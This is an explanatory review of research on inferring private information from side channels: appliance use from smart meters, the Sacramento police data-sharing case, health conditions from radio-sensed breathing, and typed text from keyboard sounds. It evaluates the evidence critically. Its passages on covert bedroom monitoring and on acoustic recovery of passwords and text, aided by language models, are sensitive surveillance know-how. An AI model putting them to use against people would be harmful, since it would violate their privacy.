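A 1,200-watt appliance that ran for five minutes would add the same 400 watts, and so would a 400-watt appliance that ran throughout. The kettle adds only 200 watts to a 30-minute reading and 100 to an hourly one. If it is on when one reading ends and the next begins, the increase is split between them. These averaged readings don't show the sharp step in power that Hart used to recognise appliances.

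Some research equipment samples the current thousands of times a second. *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with methods that use a reading every few seconds or minutes, which suit many existing smart meters better. Household meters often record even less frequently. *NILMFormer* (Petralia and Charpentier, 2025) reports that they typically give average power every 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the country.

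### Results in homes absent from training

Even with frequent readings, models perform much worse in homes they were not trained on. Ombiro (2026), in *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, used electricity readings taken about every 8 seconds in 20 British homes to detect whether a particular appliance was on at each moment. Ombiro compared seven types of model in 270 configurations, all simpler than the deep neural networks common in this field.

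Accuracy would have been a misleading measure. The microwave was on in only 0.38% of the samples, and two of the models never detected it at all, yet both were 99.6% accurate. Ombiro therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of "on" predictions that are correct. Recall, R, is the share of the appliance's running time that the model detects. A perfect score is 1, and a model that never detects the appliance scores 0.

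Ombiro first mixed samples from all the homes, so the same homes appeared in training and testing. In a second test, Ombiro used only homes the model had not trained on. For each appliance, the table gives the scores of the configuration that did best in the first test.

| Appliance | Same homes in training and test | Homes absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.556 | 0.474 |
| Washing machine | 0.532 | 0.474 |
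| Dishwasher | 0.512 | 0.224 |
| Kettle | 0.570 | 0.421 |
| Microwave | 0.324 | 0.224 |
| Weighted average | 0.548 | 0.447 |

In unfamiliar homes, the kettle model detected about 37% of the kettle's running time, and only about half of its "on" predictions were correct. The dishwasher score fell the most. Ombiro suggests that the model had learned the habits of particular households, which run the dishwasher at different times. The weighted average also makes detection of short events look better than it was, because the fridge accounts for 79% of the samples in which an appliance was on.

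A different model would probably not have closed the gap. Among the best configurations of each model, the choice of test homes explained about six times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model. A small neural network scored 0.450 in unfamiliar homes, or 0.496 after Ombiro adjusted the network's decision threshold and stopped training at a better point. Ombiro also cites a more complex network that scored 0.63 on three unfamiliar homes from the same dataset, though its researchers averaged their scores differently.

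Petralia and Charpentier tested a larger neural network, also called NILMFormer, on unfamiliar homes at three reading intervals. The French electricity company EDF uses it to show millions of customers how much power their appliances consume. The network estimates an appliance's power over time, and the study scores it with a matching ratio:

MR = Σ min(ŷ_t, y_t) / Σ max(ŷ_t, y_t)

Here ŷ_t is the estimated power and y_t the true power at time t. A ratio of 1 means the two match exactly, and 0 means they never overlap. Each range in the table covers three tests in which the network processed different lengths of recording at a time.

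| Reading interval | Appliance | Matching ratio in unfamiliar homes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Kettle | 0.45–0.53 |
| 1 minute | Dishwasher | 0.21–0.33 |
| 1 minute | Microwave | 0.05–0.11 |
| 10 minutes | Water heater | 0.67–0.69 |
| 10 minutes | Central heating | 0.52–0.53 |
| 10 minutes | Dishwasher, washing machine and dryer combined | 0.21–0.23 |
| 30 minutes | Electric car charger | 0.58–0.62 |

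The table suggests that the kind of appliance affects the score. A car charger can draw several kilowatts for hours, so it remains visible in half-hourly averages, while a microwave is hard to detect even with a reading every minute. The scores don't fall steadily as the interval gets longer, because the three datasets cover different homes and appliances.

When a meter takes a reading only every 30 minutes, other knowledge about the household can matter more than the readings. *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) studies the half-hourly meters that more than 80% of Irish households have. The researchers divided a home's electricity use into nine categories, such as cooking, washing and car charging, and measured the average error in each category's share of the total.

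In one Irish home, the researchers' system had an error of 18.08% when it used only the meter data. A short questionnaire about the home and its appliances gave an error of 3.34% without any analysis of the readings, and combining the two reduced this only to 3.17%. The individual appliances had no meters, so these errors are relative to estimates from the energy supplier's app rather than to measured use.

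The same study tested the system on homes where separate meters had recorded individual appliances. In one British home with 54 months of data, the error was 8.70% from the readings alone and 7.42% when the system also had information about the household. The readings were more useful in this home than in the Irish one. A questionnaire can't reveal how much people use the appliances they own. In another home, where the washing machine was hardly used, the system estimated 30.2 kilowatt-hours of washing in a month when the true figure was 3.4.

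A disaggregation model can attribute electricity use to appliances a home doesn't have. Nanjundamurthy and colleagues also tried an older statistical method on the British home with the long record. Electric car charging accounted for 29.4% of the method's monthly error and electric water heating for 31.6%, although the home had neither.

An observer can learn something about the people in a household from its total electricity use, without separating the appliances. Total use often rises when people get up and drops when they leave, although timers, heating and overnight charging can hide these changes. Nanjundamurthy and colleagues cite earlier research that inferred characteristics of Irish households from the pattern of their electricity use alone.

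### The Sacramento smart-meter case

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District searched its customers' electricity use for more than a decade to help police find people growing cannabis illegally. Indoor growers often use powerful lamps for many hours a day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, represented the people who challenged the programme in court. It says that police asked the utility several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers, and that the utility sent them more than 33,000 tips about supposedly high use. Neither figure appears in the court's order.

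According to EFF, the utility searched for customers with high monthly totals and also analysed hourly readings for particular patterns of consumption. Hourly readings are too coarse to show most short activities, since boiling a kettle for three minutes raises an hourly reading by only 100 watts. But they can show a large load that runs for hours, such as a set of lamps. The court saw no evidence that the utility had disclosed the hourly readings themselves. EFF objects that the utility searched them on behalf of the police and passed on what it inferred.

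High electricity use is a poor sign of cannabis growing because it has many innocent causes. In EFF's account from before the ruling, the utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain it. The threshold for suspicion also fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, equivalent to a constant load of about 3.8 kilowatts. One analyst admitted to having used 3,500 kilowatt-hours in the previous month, which is above the 2023 threshold.

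The analysts considered ethnicity as well as electricity use. EFF quotes one note that gave the reason for suspicion as "4k, Asian", meaning 4,000 kilowatt-hours and the supposed ethnicity of the residents. The analysts considered another home suspicious because "multiple Asians have reported there". Police sent accusatory letters, written only in English and Chinese, to people with above-average electricity use.

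One of the people who sued was an immigrant from Vietnam who used more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. After a mistaken tip from the utility, sheriff's deputies arrived unannounced, accused him of growing cannabis, which he had never done, and demanded to search his home. When he refused, they threatened to arrest him.

None of this required a learned model, since a spreadsheet can compare a monthly total with a threshold. The harm came from people acting on the result as though it had only one explanation. Better disaggregation might have spared some households by distinguishing a heat pump from a set of lamps, but it would also have given the utility a more detailed record of life in every home it searched, the great majority of which never came under suspicion.

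The Asian American Liberation Network and two county residents sued the utility and the city in 2022. In November 2025, the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled that the programme violated a California law that bars utilities from disclosing customers' electricity data, with narrow exceptions. The court found that regular requests covering all customers in many zip codes, without any report of a crime, did not amount to "an ongoing investigation". Investigations normally start from a particular crime or suspect. The court also dismissed a separate claim under the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. EFF interprets the ruling as a warning to public utilities throughout California that they can't give police customers' electricity data without evidence pointing to a particular crime.

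## Health from breathing, heartbeat and movement

LeakyBeam used breathing only to detect whether somebody was at home. The same small movement also shows how fast a person breathes, and over a whole night it can reflect how they sleep and which illnesses or medicines affect them.

Health monitoring covers three tasks that need different evidence. Measuring a bodily function produces a number, such as 14 breaths a minute, which researchers can check against an instrument on the body. Noticing a change means comparing a person's readings with their earlier ones. For example, MIT Spectrum (2022) describes data from Dina Katabi's work at MIT in which the gait of people with Parkinson's disease improved after they took their medication and declined as it wore off. Inferring that someone has a disease or takes a medicine means attributing a pattern to one cause. A model can do this only after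 learning from many people whose diagnoses or prescriptions were known, and it will be wrong whenever something else produces the same pattern.

### Why radio registers a breath

At 5 GHz, a frequency band that many home routers use, a radio wave is about 6 cm long:

λ = c / f = (3 × 10⁸ m/s) ÷ (5 × 10⁹ per second) = 0.06 m

Suppose a sleeper's chest rises 5 mm towards a device that sends out a wave and receives the reflection. The path becomes 5 mm shorter on the way out and 5 mm shorter on the way back, or 10 mm in all. A full wavelength corresponds to 360 degrees of phase, so for a chest movement d the phase shifts by:

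Δφ = 360° × 2d / λ = 360° × 10 mm ÷ 60 mm = 60°

A receiver that can't measure phase reliably may still detect breathing, because the mix of direct and reflected waves gets stronger and weaker as the chest moves.

A heartbeat moves the chest much less than breathing does. A movement of 0.5 mm would shift the phase by only 6 degrees at 5 GHz, which noise can easily hide. At 24 GHz, which some medical radars use, the same movement would shift it by about 29 degrees.

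Breathing and heartbeat also differ in speed. Filters can separate a breathing rate of 6 to 30 a minute from a pulse of 48 or more. The strongest rhythm left after filtering gives the rate, so this step doesn't strictly need a learned model. Larger movements are a bigger obstacle. Someone who leans 30 cm towards the device shortens the signal's path by ten wavelengths, which hides the effect of the breath.

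### Heart rate and breathing rate

*PulseFi* (Kocheta, Bhatia and Obraczka, 2025) measured breathing and heart rates with a pair of inexpensive Wi-Fi devices and a small neural network. It used data from seven people who sat between the devices, and existing recordings of 118 people who each spent a minute in each of 17 positions or activities. *Development of remote radar based vital sign acquisition* (Shaya, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested a 24 GHz radar on seated patients with non-urgent complaints in three Israeli emergency departments. The table gives average errors. The Wi-Fi results are for the recording length that worked best.

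| Study | People | Distance | Reference instrument | Heart-rate error (beats a minute) | Breathing error (breaths a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocheta and colleagues, own recordings | 7 | 1–3 m between devices | Finger oximeter | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Kocheta and colleagues, existing recordings | 118 | 1 m between devices | Smartwatch | 0.17 | No reference data |
| Shaya and colleagues | 181 for heart rate, 191 for breathing | 1–1.5 m from radar | Finger sensor and nasal tube | 1.14 | 1.0 |

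The Wi-Fi errors are smaller, but the test was probably much easier. Kocheta and colleagues cut the recordings into overlapping windows, each starting one measurement after the previous one, so neighbouring 30-second windows in the larger dataset share all but about 0.14 seconds. They also shuffled the data. If they did this before separating the training and test sets, most test windows had a near-copy in the training set.

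The team also divided the data into ten parts and tested on each in turn. Its own recordings covered only seven people, so at least one person's data must have been used for both training and testing. Even with this overlap, the heart-rate error rose to 0.89 beats a minute, from 0.51 in the ordinary test with windows of the same length. The study is good evidence that cheap Wi-Fi devices can detect a pulse, but it gives little indication of how accurately they would measure a new person's.

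The radar found the rates with filters and a search for regular rhythms, so memorised examples can't explain its accuracy. But Shaya and colleagues obtained a usable heart rate for only 181 of the 315 patients they enrolled. They discarded a measurement if the patient moved or another person entered the radar's field. They also discarded some because the reference monitor was faulty or records were missing, so the radar didn't cause all the losses.

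Accuracy also falls with distance. *A Subcarrier-Aware Approach for Robust Respiratory Monitoring with Commodity Wi-Fi* (2026) compared several ways of measuring breathing in a corridor. Their average accuracy was above 90% within 5 metres, about 80% at 10 metres and below 60% at 20 metres. The study's own method still reached 84% at 20 metres. In *Scalable Multisubject Vital Sign Monitoring With mmWave FMCW Radar and FPGA Prototyping* (2025), the breathing error for a seated person reached 2.34 breaths a minute at 7 metres, above the study's limit of 2.

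Some radar methods can measure heart rate while people move. *A systematic review of non-contact medical IoT systems for physiological biomarker monitoring* cites one whose typical error stayed below about 4 beats a minute when people moved at up to 1 metre per second, and below about 7 when they took random routes.

### Sleep stages and Parkinson's disease

The standard test of sleep is polysomnography, a night in a clinic with electrodes and other sensors attached to the body. *What Radio Waves Tell Us about Sleep* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a purpose-built radio sensor in 880 patients at two sleep laboratories. The sensor's software first extracted the patient's breathing from the reflected radio waves. A neural network then labelled each 30-second period as wakefulness, light sleep, deep sleep or REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming.

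The labels matched polysomnography 80.5% of the time, while trained technicians who label the same recording agree with each other about 83% of the time. In the larger laboratory, the network was almost as accurate with radio (80.4%) as with a breathing belt around the abdomen (81%).

The intermediate step also eases the shortage of labelled data that limits other kinds of radio sensing. Because the network takes breathing as its input, it can learn from sleep-clinic recordings made with breathing belts instead of radio. He and colleagues could draw on belt recordings from 12,672 people.

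Katabi's group had already used this approach to detect disease. James Parkinson noted a link between breathing and the illness named after him in 1817, and breathing problems often appear years before the tremor and stiffness that lead to a diagnosis. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled detection and assessment of Parkinson's disease using nocturnal breathing signals*, trained a network to give each night of breathing a score for the disease. Researchers usually summarise such scores by the area under the curve (AUC):

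AUC = P(a person with the condition scores higher than a person without it)

The study by Yang and colleagues covered 7,671 people, but most wore belts instead of being monitored by radio. The main radio test involved 53 people at home, 25 with Parkinson's and 28 without. It gave an AUC of 0.906 for single nights, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The network correctly classified 86% of the nights from people with Parkinson's and 83% of the nights from people without it. When the researchers used each person's median score over many nights, they classified all 53 people correctly, though nearly half of this group had Parkinson's, which is rare in the general population.

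Eighteen of the 28 people without Parkinson's came from studies that contributed no radio recordings of patients, so differences between the studies could have helped the network tell the two groups apart. Yang and colleagues checked this by withholding each study from training in turn, and the AUC on radio data stayed at 0.88 or above. The AUC was 0.851 on belt recordings from 1,920 people at a hospital not involved in development.

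The evidence for early detection is more limited. In one belt study, the network flagged nine of the twelve people who had no diagnosis when researchers recorded them but had one about six years later.

*Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*, a 2026 review, still cites the 86% and 83% figures but attributes them to 99 participants. Radio recordings came from 99 people, but the figures are based on only the 53 whom Yang and colleagues selected for the test.

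### Medicines and other diseases

Many antidepressants delay or reduce REM sleep. Mirzazadeh, Cadavid and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Model Detects Antidepressant Use From a Single Night of Sleep*, trained a network to recognise such effects from breathing. They used recordings from about 20,000 people, of whom 1,842 took antidepressants, and reported an average AUC of 0.84. The AUC was about 0.96 for SNRIs and between 0.90 and 0.93 for each of five SSRIs, which are among the most widely used antidepressants, but only 0.61 for bupropion, which does not usually reduce REM sleep.

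The radio part of the study was smaller, with 145 people, 42 of them on antidepressants. Mirzazadeh and colleagues averaged each person's scores over about 260 nights before calculating the AUC of 0.88, so it doesn't measure detection from a single night, even though the paper's title suggests it does. The evidence for detection from one night comes mainly from the clinic datasets, where people wore belts or nasal tubes for one to five nights.

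It is also hard to separate the effects of the drug from those of the illness, because depression and anxiety themselves alter sleep. Scores rose with the dose, and in four people whom the team followed for months, the scores changed when treatment started or stopped, which suggests that the network detects at least some effect of the drug. The scores often took several weeks to settle, so a single missed pill would be much harder to detect than an end to treatment.

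The antidepressant network first learned to reconstruct brain activity from breathing. *Physiology as Language* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied that step in recordings from 28,394 people. The average error in the reconstructed chart of brain rhythms was 7% when a belt measured breathing and 8% when radio did. Another network estimated age from the reconstructions to within five years on average, about as well as it did from real brain recordings.

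A reconstruction can't contain more information about the sleeper than the breathing signal it was made from. But the reconstructions gave much better estimates than networks trained directly on breathing, apparently because training on brain recordings had taught the model which details of a breath matter.

Buttar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Non-contact lung disease classification*, aimed two antennas at the chests of 220 seated people from about 75 cm away. Their best network was 98% accurate at distinguishing asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, interstitial lung disease, pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy lungs. They recorded the patients in a hospital and the healthy people at a university, so the network may have separated those groups partly by differences between the rooms. Such differences are less likely to explain how it told the diseases apart, since all the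 patients were recorded in the hospital.

However, Buttar and colleagues cut each recording into ten-second pieces and split them at random, so pieces from one person could appear in both training and testing. A simpler network reached 95.9% in a test that the team says used different people for training and testing. They call the work a feasibility study and say they still need to test it on unseen patients.

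A night of sleep may reveal much more than researchers have tried to infer in any of these radio studies. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) predicted 188 later conditions from one night. For each condition, the model correctly identified which of two people would develop it first at least 75% of the time. But it also used each person's age, sex and body mass index, and its sleep data came from full polysomnography, with sensors for the brain, heart, muscles and breathing. Nobody yet knows how many of the 188 could be predicted from breathing alone.

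### The case for monitoring without contact

The people who most need monitoring often tolerate it poorly. *Radar-Based Contactless Monitoring in Different Inpatient Nursing Care Settings* explains that repeated manual measurements disturb patients' rest, and that physical contact can distress them and is a risk factor for delirium. Older people, stroke patients, and people with dementia or fragile skin are especially vulnerable. Newborns in intensive care also have delicate skin. Radar needs no sensors on the body and works through blankets and incubator lids, according to *Radar-Based Monitoring*. A camera would also avoid contact, but it records the patient's face and body, and an ordinary one works poorly in the dark.

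A wearable device works only if the patient remembers to charge it and put it on, which can be hard for someone who is confused, depressed or exhausted. A bedroom sensor requires no effort from the patient and can measure every night for years. Yang and colleagues combined many nights of radio measurements from 13 people with Parkinson's and found a statistically significant decline over six months, while clinicians' ratings of the same patients showed no statistically significant decline. More sensitive measurements could shorten drug trials, which now take years to detect a change. They could also help the roughly 40% of people with Parkinson's who don't see a specialist, often because they live far from one or can't easily travel.

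Detecting when patients stop taking antidepressants could save lives. Mirzazadeh and colleagues cite research showing that about half of patients with major depression are no longer taking their medicine as prescribed six months after starting. Among 2.4 million US patients, stopping early was associated with 61% higher odds of a suicide attempt. Pharmacy records show only that someone collected the pills, but a doctor who learned within weeks that a patient had stopped taking them could call the patient.

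### Which findings would hold for an unwilling subject

Detecting that somebody is breathing requires the least cooperation. In the LeakyBeam study, an observer outside the building could often detect this from reports sent by ordinary devices indoors. A pulse is much harder to measure accurately without the person's help. Participants in the pulse studies sat still within a few metres of equipment the researchers had positioned. The lung study needed even more cooperation, since each person faced a pair of aimed antennas for 30 seconds at a time.

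Covert monitoring is easier during sleep, because even a person who hasn't consented lies still for hours in a predictable place. Yang and colleagues discarded nights when a fan or a pet spoiled the signal, and a covert observer could also wait for a better night. The observer wouldn't need labelled recordings of the target either, because the sleep, Parkinson's and antidepressant networks were tested on people absent from their training data. The Karlsruhe network, by contrast, could identify only people it had been trained on.

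The main remaining barrier is the need for a purpose-built sensor. The sleep, Parkinson's and antidepressant studies all used a dedicated radio device near the bed, and none tested whether an ordinary router could provide a clean enough breathing signal. A partner, carer or landlord with access to the bedroom could install such a device far more easily than a stranger. A sensor installed with permission also creates a risk. *Antenna Selection for Enhancing Privacy in Radar-Based Vital Sign Monitoring Systems* (Tao and Petropulu, 2025) points out that an eavesdropper could pick up the sensor's reflections and extract the patient's vital signs.

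A patient can also agree to a sensor but not want to reveal what a model infers from it. Mirzazadeh and colleagues want to detect missed medication partly because many patients hide it out of embarrassment or fear of stigma. Someone who accepts a sensor to check for sleep apnoea provides the same kind of breathing record that the antidepressant network uses. The sensor may also record the breathing of a bed partner who never agreed to it. If the record is kept, someone could later use a new model to check it for conditions that nobody knew how to detect when the patient consented.

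## Typed text from the sound and vibration of keys

Keystroke inference uses sound, vibration or radio signals to work out which keys someone pressed. Its results are easier to check than those of the health studies because researchers can compare the recovered text with the typed text character by character. The published figures can still be misleading because recovering a key, a sentence and a password are different tasks.

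For a single key, accuracy is the share of presses that a model names correctly. A sentence involves many presses, but a few can be wrong, since a reader or a language model will usually see that "attwnded" should be "attended". A password normally fails if one character is wrong, and a random one contains no clue as to which character that is. If a model gets each key right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of n correct keys in a row is:

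P = pⁿ

If a model identifies each key with 95% accuracy, it recovers a 12-character password without error 54% of the time and a 50-character sentence 8% of the time. At 80% accuracy, those rates fall to 7% and about one in 70,000.

### Why keys sound different

A single key press produces several sounds in quick succession. The switch under the cap gives way, the cap hits the body of the keyboard, and the key makes a softer sound as it springs back. The body of the keyboard alters these vibrations as it carries them, which fits Asonov and Agrawal's finding that their network had learned the positions of the keys. Vibrations from neighbouring keys travel much of the same path, so those keys sound alike. In *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*, Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023) tested a model on phone recordings of a laptop, and five of the model's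 nine mistakes were keys right next to the correct one.

The body of the keyboard is also the reason that a model may learn the keyboard instead of the key. Maurya (2026), in *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, a master's thesis from Delhi, describes a recorded keystroke as:

x = h ∗ s

Here x is the recording, s is the sound of the key itself, and h is the combined effect of the keyboard, the microphone and the room. The symbol ∗ is convolution, the operation that describes how a room adds echo to a voice. If all the training recordings come from one keyboard in one place, h never changes, so the model can score very well without separating it from s. It can learn how each key sounds through that particular h, but those patterns don't fit another keyboard, where h is different.

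The two parts are probably not as separate as they are in the formula. If a key's sound depends largely on where it strikes the plate beneath it, some of the information about the key is also information about the plate. A method that removed every trace of the keyboard might therefore remove some of the differences between keys.

### Early work on sound, vibration and radio

The earliest studies already met the main difficulties. Asonov and Agrawal's 2004 network was much less accurate on a second keyboard of the same type than on the one it was trained on. Zhuang and colleagues' 2005 method needed no labelled clicks, but it used about ten minutes of English typing. Much of the later work tried other sensors and listening positions.

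In 2011, Marquardt, Verma and colleagues reported in *(sp)iPhone* that a phone lying on a desk could pick up typing on a nearby keyboard through its accelerometer, the sensor that measures movement. Phone accelerometers of the time took too few readings per second to capture the detail of a click, so the researchers estimated whether each press came from the left or right of the keyboard and how far apart successive keys were. They then looked for dictionary words that fitted the pattern, which meant the method could not identify random strings. Harrison and colleagues describe a later smartwatch study that combined sound with wrist movement and recovered 93.75% of words.

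Fingers moving over keys also disturb Wi-Fi signals. *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text* (Okada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) cites four studies of this published between 2015 and 2023, one of them on phone passwords typed over public Wi-Fi. The 2023 study used BFI, the unencrypted channel reports that the Karlsruhe team used to recognise people. Okada and colleagues point out that radio methods need compatible equipment and a well-placed receiver. So do methods that use the radio emissions of keyboards and their cables, while methods that film the hands need a clear view. Recording sound needs only a microphone within earshot, and most people who type have several nearby.

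*A Survey on Acoustic Side Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2023) lists acoustic studies of devices other than computer keyboards, including cash machines, PIN pads, touchscreens and the wartime Enigma machine. Asonov and Agrawal had suggested touchscreens as a silent alternative to keys, but Harrison and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used a phone's own microphones to infer what was typed on its touchscreen.

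An eavesdropper can identify keys over a voice call, without being in the same room. In a 2017 study of Skype calls, the correct key was among the model's five best guesses 91.7% of the time when the researchers knew the person's typing style. Typing style can greatly affect accuracy. Harrison and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which recognition fell from 64% to 40% when people touch-typed.

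### The 2023 laptop study

Harrison and colleagues reported identifying laptop keystrokes with 95% accuracy from a recording made by a phone beside the laptop, and with 93% accuracy from a Zoom recording. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The phone result was the highest yet without a language model, and the Zoom result was the highest yet for audio recorded through calling software.

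Both results come from one MacBook Pro. The researchers pressed each of the 36 letter and digit keys 25 times in a row, varying the finger and pressure. They did this once for the phone and once for Zoom, and tested each model on 180 presses that it had not trained on. The gap between 95% and 93% is therefore about four presses, too few to show that Zoom recordings are harder to read than phone recordings.

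The experiment recorded each key separately, with all 25 presses in one recording, and nobody typed any text. In ordinary typing, the sound of one key can run into the next, and people strike a key differently depending on where their hands have just been. The test presses also came from the same recordings as the training presses, so the model could have told the keys apart by anything that changed between recordings, such as background noise. Its mistakes clustered around the correct key, which suggests that it did learn something about position, unless neighbouring keys were recorded one after another.

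The Zoom test was easier than listening in on a real call. The typist was alone in the meeting and saved the sound on the same laptop, with noise suppression at its lowest setting, so the recording differed from what another participant would have received. The software also adjusted its detection threshold until it found the correct number of key presses, which an eavesdropper wouldn't know.

Park, Ayati and Cai (2025) later improved on these figures with the same recordings. In *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models*, they averaged 96.5% on the phone recordings and 96.7% on the Zoom recordings over five training runs. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a lucky run, but it doesn't show whether the method would work on a second laptop.

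### Language models that correct the mistakes

Park and colleagues also asked a large language model to correct the typing errors in the recovered text. The same team extended this work a few months later in *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable* (Ayati, Park and colleagues, 2025). They built 1,000 English sentences from Harrison's recordings of single key presses and added artificial noise at three levels. At the middle level, about 85% of the characters were still correct.

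They scored the text with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares words and short runs of words with the original and gives 1 for a perfect match. The uncorrected text from the phone recordings scored only 0.078, partly because a single wrong character spoils a whole word. If 85% of characters are right, a five-letter word is entirely correct about 44% of the time and a run of four such words about 4% of the time. Correction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, raised the score to 0.916.

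With the strongest noise, about 70% of characters were right, and correction raised the score from 0.021 to 0.638. A model about one sixty-seventh the size of GPT-4o, trained specifically for this task, scored nearly as well, with 0.908 at the middle noise level and 0.623 at the highest.

The results show that a language model can repair English in which one character in seven is wrong, but they are weaker evidence about eavesdropping. The recordings contained no presses of the space bar, so the researchers assumed that a model would recognise spaces as reliably as other keys. This assumption matters because a correction program depends heavily on knowing where words begin and end. The noise was a steady artificial hiss, unlike the voices and crockery in a café. The sentences consisted of separate key presses from one laptop, so the test did not include continuous typing or an unfamiliar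 keyboard.

Ayati and colleagues argue that passphrases (passwords made of several ordinary words) are also at risk because a language model can reconstruct them from patterns in language. They did not test this on passphrases.

### Text without labelled recordings

In these studies, the language model receives only the finished text. If the acoustic model has confused two keys throughout, the language model can detect this only from the spelling, without access to the sounds. Okada and colleagues used the language model earlier in the process. Like Zhuang and colleagues, they sorted similar clicks into groups without knowing which keys had made them. Their method keeps a range of possible letters for each group instead of assigning one immediately. It repeatedly revises its estimates, using a language model trained only on text to assess which letters fit the context. A larger language model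 corrects the text during this process.

The method doesn't train on earlier recordings, so it can't be trained on the wrong keyboard. It works out the keys separately for each recording, which must contain enough typing in ordinary English.

The researchers tested it on four laptops from different manufacturers. On each, a person typed three business-like emails of about 430 characters while a phone beside the laptop recorded the sound. The score is:

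Score = 1 − d / L

Here d is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the recovered text into the original, and L is the length of the longer text. Subtracting the score from 1 gives an error rate very close to the character error rate used for recovered screens. The table compares the method with two older ways of assigning letters, whose output a large language model also corrected.

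| Method | Error after 150 keystrokes | Error after 200 | Error after 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okada and colleagues, full method | 5.9% | 2.3% | About 2% |
| The same without the larger language model | 40.1% | 28.7% | 11.7% |
| Older method based on letter statistics | 60.3% | 53.0% | 26.8% |
| Older method based on a dictionary | 68.9% | 62.0% | 59.3% |

At the study's typical pace of about 185 characters a minute, 150 keystrokes take about 49 seconds. With 100 keystrokes, the full method's error was 56%, and results varied widely between laptops and texts. The large change in error between 100 and 150 keystrokes suggests that the method either assigns letters consistently or largely fails. A short search query would usually provide too few keystrokes, unless the recording also contained other typing.

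The team then tested the same laptops in harder conditions. A contact microphone, which picks up vibration in a solid object, recorded typing from 3 metres away on the same desk. After 200 keystrokes, the error was about 10% or less on all four laptops. With the contact microphone on the far side of a wall and the laptop on a desk near the wall, it took 150 to 250 keystrokes to reach this level. On Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Zoom calls, it generally took 200 to 250. These recordings came from another participant in the call, which makes the test more realistic than the 2023 Zoom test, but the researchers had switched off noise suppression in all three services. They acknowledge that strong suppression makes the attack less practical.

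Most recordings came from a quiet room, at about 35 decibels. In a separate test with one laptop and one text, the team played noise through a loudspeaker. A steady hiss made little difference to the results from the desk and call recordings, even at 60 decibels. A babble of voices at 60 decibels, roughly the level of ordinary conversation, pushed the error for the desk recording above 60%, and more typing didn't help. With the same babble, the method failed on the call recording after 200 keystrokes but had an error of only 3% after 300. On the recording through the wall, it failed with either kind of noise at 50 decibels. Even unrelated English texts share some letters in the same order, so an error of 70% or 80% probably means the method recovered almost nothing.

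The method needed a person to check the detected keystrokes by eye, correct them where necessary, and identify one press of the space bar by ear. The main tests covered only lower-case letters, spaces, commas and full stops. Correcting mistakes while typing does not necessarily prevent the text from being recovered. In one further recording, the method found all 12 presses of the Shift key and all 23 of the Backspace key, with three false alarms, and the final text had an error of 2.8%.

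### Thirty-seven keyboards

The Delhi thesis, dated August 2026, takes the opposite approach. It uses labelled recordings from many keyboards to train a model, and aims for one that also works on a new keyboard. *DECKER* (Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper, had presented the main results in June. The recordings cover 53 people and 37 laptop keyboards in quiet, moderately noisy and very noisy places, and include sound from calls.

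Four ordinary models were right 88.5% to 95.3% of the time on keyboards they had been trained on, but only 47.9% to 58.1% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Combining two models helped only a little, reaching 66.2% at best. Maurya and colleagues then built a model, also called DECKER, designed to discard what is specific to each keyboard. It reached 98.9% on familiar keyboards and 81.3% on unfamiliar ones.

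A second program was trained to guess the keyboard from DECKER's internal description of a keystroke, to test how much information about the keyboard remained in it. The program was right 21.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% without the step that evens out differences between keyboards. If it was choosing among all 37 keyboards, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, so the description still contained some information about the keyboard.

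Other changes also reduced DECKER's accuracy, to 82.7% for people absent from its training data, 78.9% in noisier places and 74.6% when the sound was recorded with a different kind of microphone or over a call. Each test changed only one of these conditions, but someone listening in a café would usually face several at once.

The researchers also cut the recordings into single keystrokes using a log of when each key was pressed, which an eavesdropper would not have. Shifting the cuts at random by up to 30 milliseconds lowered the model's accuracy from 81.3% to 69.6%. A different model in the thesis, which worked on continuous recordings of calls, had a character error rate of 16.4% in familiar conditions and 27.5% with unfamiliar keyboards and call services. Seven other models had error rates of 44% to 54% in the unfamiliar conditions.

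Maurya then let language models choose among DECKER's five best guesses for each key. The strongest was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

| Language model | Characters correct | Sentences recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 86.9% | 58.7% |
| FLAN-T5 Base | 89.4% | 62.1% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 91.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 72.8% |

The order of the models is plausible, but the sentence figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy for single keys. Maurya and colleagues timed the method on sentences of 40 to 60 characters. If 81.3% of keys are right and the mistakes are independent, only about one in 4,000 sentences of 40 characters should be entirely correct, but the thesis reports 42.6% before any language model is involved. The figure after correction is also hard to explain. The correct key was among the five best guesses 95.7% of the time, so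 under the same assumption the language model should have all 40 correct keys to choose from in only about 17% of sentences.

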